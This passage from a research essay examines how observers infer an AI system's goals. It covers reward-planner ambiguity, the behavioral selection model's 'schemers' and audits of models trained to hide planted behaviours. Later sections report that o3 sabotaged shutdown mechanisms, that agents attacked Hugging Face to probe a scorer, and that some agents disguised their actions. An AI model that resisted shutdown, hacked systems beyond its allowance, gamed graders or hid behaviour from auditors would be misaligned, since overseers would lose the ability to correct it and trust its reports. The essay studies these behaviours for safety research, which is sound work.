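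The result would depend on how closely the behaviour predicted by the best remaining goal matches that predicted by the true one, so the researchers would need to vary this. Almost any method would look good in a test with only "seeks the coin" and "follows the light" if the two agreed in 70 per cent of cases. At 90 per cent agreement, the agent would go to the coin as often as a coin seeker with a 10 per cent error rate, and at 100 per cent every method would fail. The researchers would also need to vary whether the method knows the agent's error rate, and include agents that are clumsy or lack information but whose goals are on the list.

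Simulated agents that plan for a given reward are the best place to start, because their goals are certain. Trained systems would be a more realistic test, but researchers would first have to confirm that each system had learned its intended goal. At least for systems and goals like those tested, the rate of missed cases would then give an estimate of *m*, the probability in the no-alternatives argument that a search misses an existing rival.

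## What is lost when the set of candidates is widened?

If the true goal may be missing from the list, adding candidates can only raise the chance that it is included. But adding candidates usually also increases the number that fit the behaviour, and can't reduce it. Some of the additions may predict exactly the same behaviour as the true goal, in which case the observer can't tell which candidate is correct even though the true goal is on the list. Choosing a candidate class therefore involves a trade-off between coverage, the chance that the class contains the true goal, and identifiability, the ability to pick out that goal from the behaviour.

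### Adding more goals

Suppose the coin in the forked levels is round, yellow, shiny and spinning, and the observer considers every goal of reaching an object with one or more of these features. Four features give 15 such goals, from "reach something round" to "reach something round, yellow, shiny and spinning". If nothing else in the levels has any of these features, all 15 lead the agent to the coin. Ten features would give 1,023 such goals.

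The observer can still distinguish the goals by adding four more kinds of level, each with a coin that lacks one feature. Each further feature roughly doubles the number of goals but requires only one more kind of level, so widening the set this way is practical as long as the observer can vary the features separately.

More is lost by widening the behavioural model. The methods described so far mostly assume that the agent chooses well, apart from random mistakes. A wider class would also include agents that make systematic mistakes, and testing on further levels cannot distinguish some of these agents from competent agents with other goals.

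### Explaining behaviour by a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) study this wider class in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were concerned with the preferences of humans, whose mistakes are often systematic. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

Armstrong and Mindermann explain an agent's behaviour with a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner *p*. The reward function represents what the agent wants. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows the environment and what the agent would do in every state. Such an observer can already predict every action and would learn nothing more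 by watching.

Compatibility alone doesn't restrict the reward at all, because for any R, some planner returns π regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and others, which implies that whatever policy someone follows when acting on the agent's behalf, some reward function would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

At least five pairs explain an agent that always takes the coin's branch:

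| Pair | What the planner does | What the reward function assigns |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*, R) | Takes the route that earns the most | 1 for the coin, 0 for the exit |
| (−*p*, −R) | Takes the route that earns the least | −1 for the coin, 0 for the exit |
| (*p*_π, 0) | Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| (*p*_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for any action that π takes, 0 for the others |
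| (−*p*_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for any action that π takes, 0 for the others |

The first is a rational agent that values coins, and the second is an anti-rational agent that dislikes them. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate because they only restate the policy as a planner and a reward. All five produce the same behavior at every fork and in every other level anyone could build.

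The noisy model has the same ambiguity. At a fork, the probability of each branch depends on β multiplied by the branch's reward, so reversing the signs of both leaves the probabilities unchanged. An agent with β = 2 that values the coin at 1 takes the coin's branch 88 per cent of the time, and so does an agent with β = −2 that values it at −1. Researchers who use this model assume that β is positive, so they never infer the second agent's values.

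An observer who only wants to predict this agent can do so equally well with the wrong pair of planner and reward. The difference matters if the planner changes while the reward stays the same, as might happen when further training makes a system more competent. A better planner would make the first agent collect coins more efficiently, but a rational planner would make the second agent start avoiding them.

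### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't settle it

An observer might hope to rule out the strange pairs by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, K(*p*, R), by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then show that degenerate pairs are always close to the minimum:

1. Take any compatible pair. The short instruction "apply *p* to R" turns it into the policy π.
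2. Another short instruction turns π into a degenerate pair, for example "follow π whatever the reward, and set every reward to 0".

If these instructions add at most *c* bits to the program, then for every compatible pair

K(*p*_π, 0) ≤ K(*p*, R) + *c*

This includes the simplest compatible pair. If that pair takes 10,000 bits and *c* is 50, the degenerate pair takes at most 10,050. The same argument applies to the other two degenerate pairs. The anti-rational pair is also about as complex as the original, because a program can produce either from the other by reversing two signs. "Take the least" is as short an instruction as "take the most", so simplicity gives an observer almost no basis for choosing between the first two rows of the table.

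Armstrong and Mindermann considered several other measures of simplicity. Counting computing time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem, since a planner that outputs π directly takes no longer to run than π itself. Penalising only complex rewards or only complex planners doesn't help either, because an all-zero reward and a greedy planner are both about as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table, but one could build others by using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

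### Assumptions and replies

The result depends on the programming language. In a language that encodes the intended pair as the single symbol "0" and every other pair as an extremely long string, the intended pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the instructions above are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

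A larger gap in the argument is that a pair close to the minimum complexity can still be much less probable than the simplest pair. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit, so a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. If the intended pair were the simplest way to produce the policy, the prior could still strongly favour it over the degenerate pairs.

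To close this gap, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is far from the simplest, and they give three reasons. A reasonable pair would have to record how strong each human bias is, for instance that irrelevant numbers seem to affect the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It would also have to answer questions people disagree on, such as which choices are rational, and the policy doesn't contain those answers. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

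These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but a complicated pair may still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour. In physics, one could similarly describe the history of the universe as an empty beginning plus a "law" that lists every event. That description is never much longer than the shortest one, yet few physicists would give up simplicity as a criterion because of it.

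The conjecture is also less convincing for some trained systems than for people. If an agent in a small maze nearly always takes the shortest route to the coin, "plans well and wants the coin" may well be the shortest description of everything it does. The conjecture is more plausible for a large language model with thousands of irregular habits. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity barely distinguishes the intended pair from the anti-rational one.

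Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. One example is the assumption that β is positive. A trained system's high score in training does not justify this assumption, because the anti-rational agent takes the same actions and so earns the same score.

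Evidence other than behaviour may help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She might want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. Both goals explain the call, although they are opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could inspect it to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or when they are low.

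This works only if variables with names like "card estimate" represent what their names suggest, and the numbers in a trained network don't have names. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a function for turning it into beliefs and preferences. Armstrong left his answer for a later post.

### The class of all computable hypotheses

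The limiting case of a wide class is one that contains every computable hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to make predictions with such a class in 1964. His prior, M, gives each hypothesis a weight that shrinks as the length of its shortest program grows. For a record of observations *x* and any computable distribution μ, up to a constant factor,

M(*x*) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(*x*)

M therefore never gives a record a much lower probability than the true distribution does, if we allow for the true distribution's complexity. According to *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, this property is central to the proof that M's predictions converge to the right ones.

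*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* reports Solomonoff's strong guarantee that the expected sum of the squared differences between his predictions and the true probabilities is bounded by the complexity of the true distribution. If that complexity is 100 bits, the expected sum is at most about 100, however long the record. The predicted probability would then be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 10,000 times on average. The observer doesn't have to list any hypotheses, and only needs to assume that the process behind the data is computable.

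Nobody can carry out the calculation, because M isn't computable. M also depends on which universal computer is used to define the length of a program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that changing the computer changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant, so the method eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this defence fails in practice, because no approximation that a computer could run is guaranteed to converge on every computable process.

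Even someone who could compute M would not necessarily learn the agent's goal. One program in the class might plan a route to the coin, another might do the same with both signs reversed, and a third might follow a table of actions without representing any goal. If all three give the same probability to every action, M predicts equally well whichever is right. Perfect prediction does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer can predict everything from the outset.

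The bound also doesn't limit when the errors occur. A predictor could be right in 10,000 training levels and wrong in the first level where the coin and the exit are in different places. It would learn from more levels like that one, but a developer deciding whether to release a system needs a good prediction before the situation changes.

### Narrowing the class by what is known about training

An observer can ask which goals the training process would have favoured, rather than considering every computable goal. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a method for this called the behavioral selection model. One of them explains it further in a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*.

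The model describes the inside of an AI system in terms of "cognitive patterns", which compete to control its behaviour. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others, depending on what they make the system do. To find candidates, the observer draws a graph of the possible consequences of the system's actions. For example, passing a test leads to a high score, the high score leads training to strengthen the pattern responsible, and the pattern then influences what the system does after release. The observer then asks which patterns would act in ways that cause training to select them. The later post gives three main answers:

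- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, and try to be selected because that would give them the power to get it.
- Kludges want a collection of things that happened to go with selection in training, such as making particular tests pass or flattering the user.

This can generate candidates as well as exclude them, since the graph may include a goal the observer hadn't thought of. But the model doesn't determine which of the three types a system is. If a single kind of behaviour scores highest in training, an ideal pattern of any of the three types will produce it, including cheating on tests where that raises the score. The types behave differently after release, when a schemer might disable oversight, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training.

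The model's three types also gain coverage partly by grouping many rival goals together. The post describes a schemer's long-term goal as "almost-arbitrary", so knowing that a system is a schemer helps predict how it will treat training but reveals very little about what it wants. "Kludge" is almost as broad. In CoinRun, "move right", "reach the wall" and "reach the coin" all correlated with reward, so all three would count as kludges.

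It also omits some possible origins of a goal. Habryka, a critic cited in the post, objects that a system may change its motivations by reflecting on them, and the post concedes that this "might be the dominant cause". The post also says that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from natural selection among our ancestors, and that something similar will probably happen in AI systems once they can remember more and communicate better with one another. The original training would then be a poor guide to the system's later goals.

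*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* also suggests that the structure behind a model's behaviour may not fit a short description in English. For example, a model's tendency to flatter could come from seeking approval, following instructions and being uncertain, all interacting. A list of separate motives would then miss the true explanation, even if it included each ingredient. The post recommends examining the model's internals and intervening on the model, as well as observing its ordinary behaviour.

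Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use a different part of training to narrow the class. A language model first learns to predict text, and so learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. As one piece of evidence, they report that when Claude Opus 4 was given the beginning of a thought about its "secret goal", it completed the thought with making paperclips. This is a standard example from stories about dangerous AI, and the model's later training is very unlikely to have encouraged it.

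Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. If developers trained an assistant to keep users engaged, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user lost interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. They also note that networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have mastered chess and Go without first learning any characters. The more a language model learns in later training, the less its goals need to resemble a character's.

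The persona model and the behavioral selection model are both based on facts about training, but they lead to different lists of candidate goals. Keeping only the goals that appear on both lists risks excluding the system's actual goal, and keeping all of them widens the set of candidates again.

### Checking whether the narrower class still contains the truth

The behavioral selection model implies that more reinforcement learning might make a system more inclined to seek reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during capabilities-focused training that included no safety training.

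A model whose goal is a high score and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave alike when the score rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by training one copy on invented documents in which the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, prefers code style A and the developers prefer style B. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses style A more often than the second does, the model is following the grader's preference over the developers'.

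An earlier version of the test failed because it changed the model's belief about only one party. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted that style. Making the model believe that two parties disagreed ruled out this explanation for its behavior.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly over users, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader.

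In the o3 models, the preference for the grader grew while preferences between the other parties changed much less during training. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 per cent.

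This is good evidence that knowing how a model was trained can suggest a candidate worth taking seriously, although it comes from a single training run. It doesn't show that the list of candidates is complete, because Højmark and colleagues chose the parties in advance and acknowledge that one they left out might influence the model more. Their test also can't distinguish a fitness-seeker, which wants the grader's approval for its own sake, from a schemer, which wants it as a means to something else.

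To test whether a narrowed class covers the goals that training produces, researchers would need many systems that acquired their goals in training, and another way to establish those goals later. Langosco and colleagues did the latter in part by letting the CoinRun agent walk through the wall. Planted goals are less useful because researchers choose them, so they reveal little about which goals training tends to produce. One team would see only the training setup and list the candidate goals. A second team, without seeing that list, would investigate what each system pursues. If the list included the goals of all 60 systems in such a study, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that it misses the goals of fewer than about 5 per cent of similar systems. Sixty variations on one game would support a much weaker conclusion about other kinds of training.

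The researchers would also have to measure how much the list narrows the class. A list that included "some kludge" would almost never miss the system's goal, but it would hardly help predict what the system will do next. For each system, they could count how many of the listed goals still fit its behaviour in training, and how often those goals lead to different choices in a new environment.

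## How well do investigators find a goal when they have no list?

Of the three methods for inferring a goal, behavioural audits leave the most room for goals that nobody listed beforehand. To test how well investigators find a goal without a list, researchers train a goal or tendency into a language model, keep it secret, and compare the investigators' answers with it.

### How an audit works, and where it is closed

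An auditor prompts a model, reads the responses, forms a suspicion and writes further prompts to test it. The auditor may be a person or another language model. Either can begin with no idea what to look for, but auditors often fix part of the search in advance.

The most restricted audits start from a list of suspected behaviours. To test whether a model flatters its users, for example, the auditor writes prompts that invite flattery and counts how often the responses contain it. This can estimate flattery well, but the auditor will notice other tendencies only by luck.

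Prepared scenarios also restrict the search. Petri, an automated auditing tool, turns short written instructions, or "seeds", into full conversations with the model being investigated. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with its 106 default seeds. They describe these seeds as covering a fairly narrow set of scenarios, mostly opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. A model with odd views on farming could go through most of these conversations without the subject coming up.

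The categories used to score the conversations further restrict what investigators can find. Sheshadri and colleagues collected about 318 conversations per model and kept the 50 that Petri's judge, itself a language model, rated highest for concerning and bizarre behaviour combined. This step could easily filter out a tendency that looks neither worrying nor odd in a single conversation, even if the scenarios had brought it out.

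In an open investigation, the auditor has to describe the goal without a list of candidates. Someone with a list that includes "defers to users even when they are wrong" may recognise this behaviour after one or two examples. Without the list, the same examples might suggest politeness or a weak grasp of the subject, and the auditor has to find a description that fits them and predicts further cases. Somebody then has to decide whether the description is close enough to the true goal.

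### One hidden goal, four human teams and an automated investigator

Samuel Marks and others introduced this kind of test in a 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. Four teams of human auditors then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is a good result for such a hard task, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. If each team had the same chance of success, any chance between about 20 and 99 per cent would be compatible with this result. The researchers also can't rerun the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

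Auditors' access to a model can matter as well as their skill. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box access, which lets auditors prompt a model but not examine its internals, was not enough to identify them.

Language models can play the same game many times because each run starts with no memory of the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, describes three automated auditors, only one of which received a description of the behaviour it was investigating.

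| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Find the hidden goal from the human teams' game | 13 per cent of runs, or 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many runs |
| Build a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named | 88 per cent of runs produced a test that told models with the behaviour from models without it |
| Hold hundreds of conversations and collect anything concerning | 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person has to review the many transcripts it collects |

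We would expect a gap like the one between 13 and 88 per cent if thinking of the goal were the hard part, but the two tasks also differed in other ways. The open investigation concerned a single model that the researchers had trained to hide its goal. The tests covered a range of behaviours, and the failures in those tests clustered in a few subtle or rare ones. A fairer comparison would give half the investigators the name of the hidden goal and keep everything else the same.

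Anthropic reports that single investigators tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so it combined many runs. If runs succeeded independently, there would be a 43 per cent chance that at least one of just four runs succeeded. Many runs combined succeeded only 42 per cent of the time, so the runs probably shared some mistakes, or the combining agent sometimes overlooked a correct answer.

The investigators relied heavily on evidence other than the model's behaviour, and tools for examining its internals and searching its training data were key to winning the game. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator agent, which might therefore do worse on a new one.

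### Fifty-six models with fourteen hidden behaviours

AuditBench is a larger collection of test cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

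Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in an ordinary language model, Llama 3.3 70B, in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour in tests, and then told these models that they were PRISM-4.

Many of the models readily described their hidden behaviour when asked. Those trained on documents did so for about 51 per cent of test prompts, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The researchers therefore trained every model to hide its behaviour, using one of two methods. The milder method only trained the model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stronger one also penalised answers that admitted it. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of planting method and secrecy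 training.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten predictions, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with batches of varied prompts | 58.0 |
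| User sampling, with batches of varied prompts | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with batches of varied prompts | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without the batches | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri's conversations from the default seeds | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a message. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply. All three can draw out information that a model doesn't reveal when it answers as an assistant, but they helped only when an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 different prompts at a time and collected the results. Honesty steering, which alters the target's internal activity to make its answers more honest, did considerably worse than ordinary chat.

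User sampling can give the investigator an idea it lacks. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, because it behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write user messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how it treated staff of different AI companies. With the milder secrecy training, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

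Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. Text completion in batches succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, probably because such models can reproduce text similar to their training documents. On models trained on conversations with the stronger secrecy training, the average across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The overall figure of 58 per cent therefore depends on giving each kind of training equal weight. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which kind best reflects how difficult future systems will be to audit.

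### Failures to propose a goal and failures to accept it

A success rate doesn't show where an unsuccessful investigation went wrong. The investigator may never have elicited the relevant behaviour, may have seen it without thinking of the goal behind it, or may have thought of the goal and then rejected it. We can write the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(evidence) · P(proposes the goal | evidence) · P(accepts the goal | proposes it)

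For example, if an investigator elicits the evidence 80 per cent of the time, then proposes the right goal half the time and accepts it 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 36 per cent of cases. A perfect method of weighing candidates would raise this only to 40 per cent, while always proposing the right goal would double it to 72 per cent.

AuditBench has examples of failures at the first two stages. Investigators with the plain text-completion tool did not use it in two thirds of their runs. They found only about 15 per cent of the behaviours that the batched version reliably exposed, so they often lacked evidence that was easy to get.

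In other cases, investigators had the evidence but didn't propose the right goal. One model, when given impossible programming problems, hardcoded the answers to the test cases and presented the result as a complete solution. A tool for reading its internal activity returned labels about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Investigators responded with generic questions about puzzles and code, and never probed for hardcoded answers. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the escalation directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

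Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool uncovers accurate evidence, or even a description of the behaviour, but doesn't help the agent using it. They observe that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a given hypothesis but hard to generate the right one from many possibilities. This supports the claim that proposing goals should have its own method, including a source of candidates, which a method that only evaluates candidates lacks.

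AuditBench measures acceptance less well. An investigator that lists the true behaviour tenth, behind nine false ones, scores the same as one that is certain of the truth. The success rates therefore measure how often the behaviour reached the final list, not how often the investigator would have acted on it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators sometimes saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as incidental.

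The investigator's notes could help separate these failures. The investigator keeps a running file of candidate behaviours and cuts it to at most ten at the end. Researchers could check how often the true behaviour entered the file and how often the investigator then removed it.

Accepting a false candidate too early can also prevent an investigator from proposing the true one. Investigators that read Petri's summaries probed the target about a third as often as those with ordinary chat. Half of these investigators used their probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which investigators without Petri almost never raised. Investigators with the summaries identified the model that cared strongly about animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for ordinary chat. But they also identified the model that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with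 17 for ordinary chat. A ready-made set of scenarios can therefore help investigators find the goals it brings out but distract them from others.

### An auditor told to commit

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, gave their auditor only one guess when testing whether a copy of a secretive model is easier to question than the original. They made the copy by training an ordinary model to imitate an AuditBench model's answers to everyday requests. They hoped the copy would pick up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it.

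The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had no list of candidates. It read between 1 and 50 answers from a model and described the model's hidden behaviour in its own words. Its instructions allowed it to conclude that there was no hidden behaviour, but also told it to commit to the single most likely one "even if the evidence is weak". The second instruction drops Lipton's requirement that the best explanation also be good enough.

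A judge who knew the true goal graded each description. When a system prompt told the model to state its goal and never deny having one, the auditor identified at least the right topic 78 per cent of the time from three of a copy's answers, and 38 per cent of the time from three of an original's. With 20 answers, the figures were 87 per cent for the copies and 80 per cent for the originals. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works on the copies, because Prasanna and colleagues saved several versions of each copy during training and used the one that disclosed its hidden behaviour most often. They could identify that version only because they already knew the behaviour.

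The auditor found topics more easily than exact behaviours. For the animal welfare model, it typically wrote that the model advocated for animals, but missed that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals. With 50 answers, the auditor described the behaviour exactly in 49 per cent of cases for the copies and 62 per cent for the originals. A developer who knew only the topic might have trouble predicting when the model would withhold information.

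The auditor also reported hidden behaviours in models that had none. When it read 50 answers from the ordinary Llama model, produced under the same demanding prompt, it correctly concluded only 8 per cent of the time that the model had no hidden behaviour. This was partly because the prompt forced the model to make up a goal, usually something about keeping users engaged. With a prompt that gave the model a name but mentioned no goal, the auditor was still right only 53 per cent of the time.

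Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour, and the auditor always reports something for those that do. If it also reports something for 47 per cent of the others, a report raises the probability of a hidden behaviour from 50 to about 68 per cent. Under the demanding prompt, the auditor reports something for 92 per cent of the others, so a report raises the probability only to about 52 per cent. The false reports were mostly vague, so a specific description that recurs in answer after answer is much stronger evidence than a report of a general aim to engage users.

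False alarms like these are failures of acceptance, and researchers can measure them only by including benign models in the test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

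### Researchers conceived every planted goal

In all these experiments, somebody thought of the goal before training it into a model. The scores therefore measure how well investigators find goals that other people have already thought of and described. They don't measure how well investigators would find goals nobody has thought of, the "unconceived alternatives" that worried Kyle Stanford. Researchers can't fill this gap by planting more goals, because they would have to think of those too.

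In AuditBench, the researchers chose the behaviours, Claude models wrote the conversations and documents that planted them, and the investigator that tried to guess them was another Claude model. An idea that comes easily to one of these models probably comes fairly easily to the others.

The scoring is also closed, because the judge compares an investigator's predictions only with the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the tendencies that Llama already had, and they note that investigators may discover some of these. An investigator that correctly described such a tendency would get no credit, even though it might be the most valuable finding in a real audit.

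Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its internal representations. A goal that developed gradually over long training might leave more diffuse traces.

The scores still give a rough estimate of *m*, the chance in the no-alternatives argument that a search misses something. If an audit detects 58 per cent of hidden behaviours and never raises false alarms, *m* is 0.42, and a clean result raises the probability that a model has no hidden behaviour from 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. If the audit detects only 22.2 per cent, the average for the hardest AuditBench models, the probability rises to about 56 per cent. For goals that the investigator would struggle to conceive, *m* could be close to 1, and a clean audit would then be almost no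 evidence that the model lacks them.

Audits of real models sometimes find tendencies that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its broad-search agent brought out the "spiritual bliss" state described in the Claude 4 system card, in which conversations drift towards spiritual themes. This result doesn't show how many other unexpected tendencies the search missed.

### Why some models resisted being shut down

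Outside these games, investigators have no known goal to check their answers against. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could continue, sometimes even when it had been told to allow the shutdown.

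One explanation for the sabotage is that the model wanted to preserve itself. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed another explanation, that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task and its instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first.

To tell them apart, the team changed the instructions in two ways. When they explicitly said that complying with the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. When they removed the conflict by asking the models to shut down only after finishing the task, the models complied perfectly. A model with a strong goal of staying on should have resisted in both cases, because it would still have been shut down.

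The tests count against a strong drive to survive, but not against a weak one that clear instructions can override. The team acknowledges this and concludes that the environment has too many confounding factors to provide compelling evidence of self-preservation.

The investigators also found a possible explanation beyond the original two by reading the models' reasoning. Gemini's reasoning often treated the whole situation as a puzzle in which getting around the shutdown might be the real test. In the discussion of the post, one investigator compares this to an escape room. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, a player may assume that the announcement is part of the game.

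Some commenters were not persuaded. One argued that the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, but did not find this reason strong enough to override an explicit instruction. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. An investigator replied that resisting shutdown to finish the current task is different from having a lasting preference for survival across tasks, and he thought the narrower kind of resistance was enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that the narrower kind was what worried him, because a model could work out afresh in every task that it should avoid being shut down.

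By this point they mostly agreed about what the models had done, but they disagreed about what would happen under other conditions and whether a general instruction to put human control first would keep working as models became more capable. Another commenter suggested training a goal into the model instead of giving it in the prompt, which would show whether the model resists without conflicting instructions.

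The ambiguity explanation also has weaknesses. One commenter pointed out that the original warning was not very ambiguous. Someone told before a quiz to let a visitor take their pen would not normally hide it. Palisade had also tried several wordings, the firmest of which put allowing shutdown above "literally any other instruction". *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but that it often persisted in OpenAI's reasoning models. The exact wording therefore seems to matter more than we would expect if the models only needed to know which instruction took priority.

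Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and confirms that the strength and clarity of the instruction affect resistance. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Uncertainty about priorities doesn't obviously explain this. Still, the paper's title attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks, which is closer to the DeepMind team's explanation than to a general wish to survive.

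### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the automated scorer worked, although stealing the answers would have been an obvious motive. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning.

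Theft is a poor explanation for the attack. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string, and the agents had worked out how to produce these strings within hours of starting to communicate, well before the attack. They held back because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the string in an unintended way. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, but because the agents believed it existed, they had little use for more answers and a strong reason to find out how the scoring worked.

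Many of the agents were also convinced, often correctly, that their own tasks were impossible, which would have made searching for legitimate solutions pointless. They wrote in their messages and reasoning that they hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal details of the scorer. Interest in the attack later fell, partly because it had produced nothing useful for deceiving the scorer, although many of the agents' runs had also ended by then.

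If the agents had been unable to produce the strings, both motives would have predicted much the same attack. Their earlier success provides the kind of contrast that the coin example's training levels lacked. However, METR did not create this contrast by experiment, and it could not query the main model involved to test, for example, how the model would act if it knew that the scorer never read transcripts.

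The records are imperfect evidence of motive. METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and a small fraction of the activity was missing. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents being studied disguised some of their actions, although the cases METR found were small tests. They did not appear to disguise their reasoning, which makes it more useful for inferring their goals.

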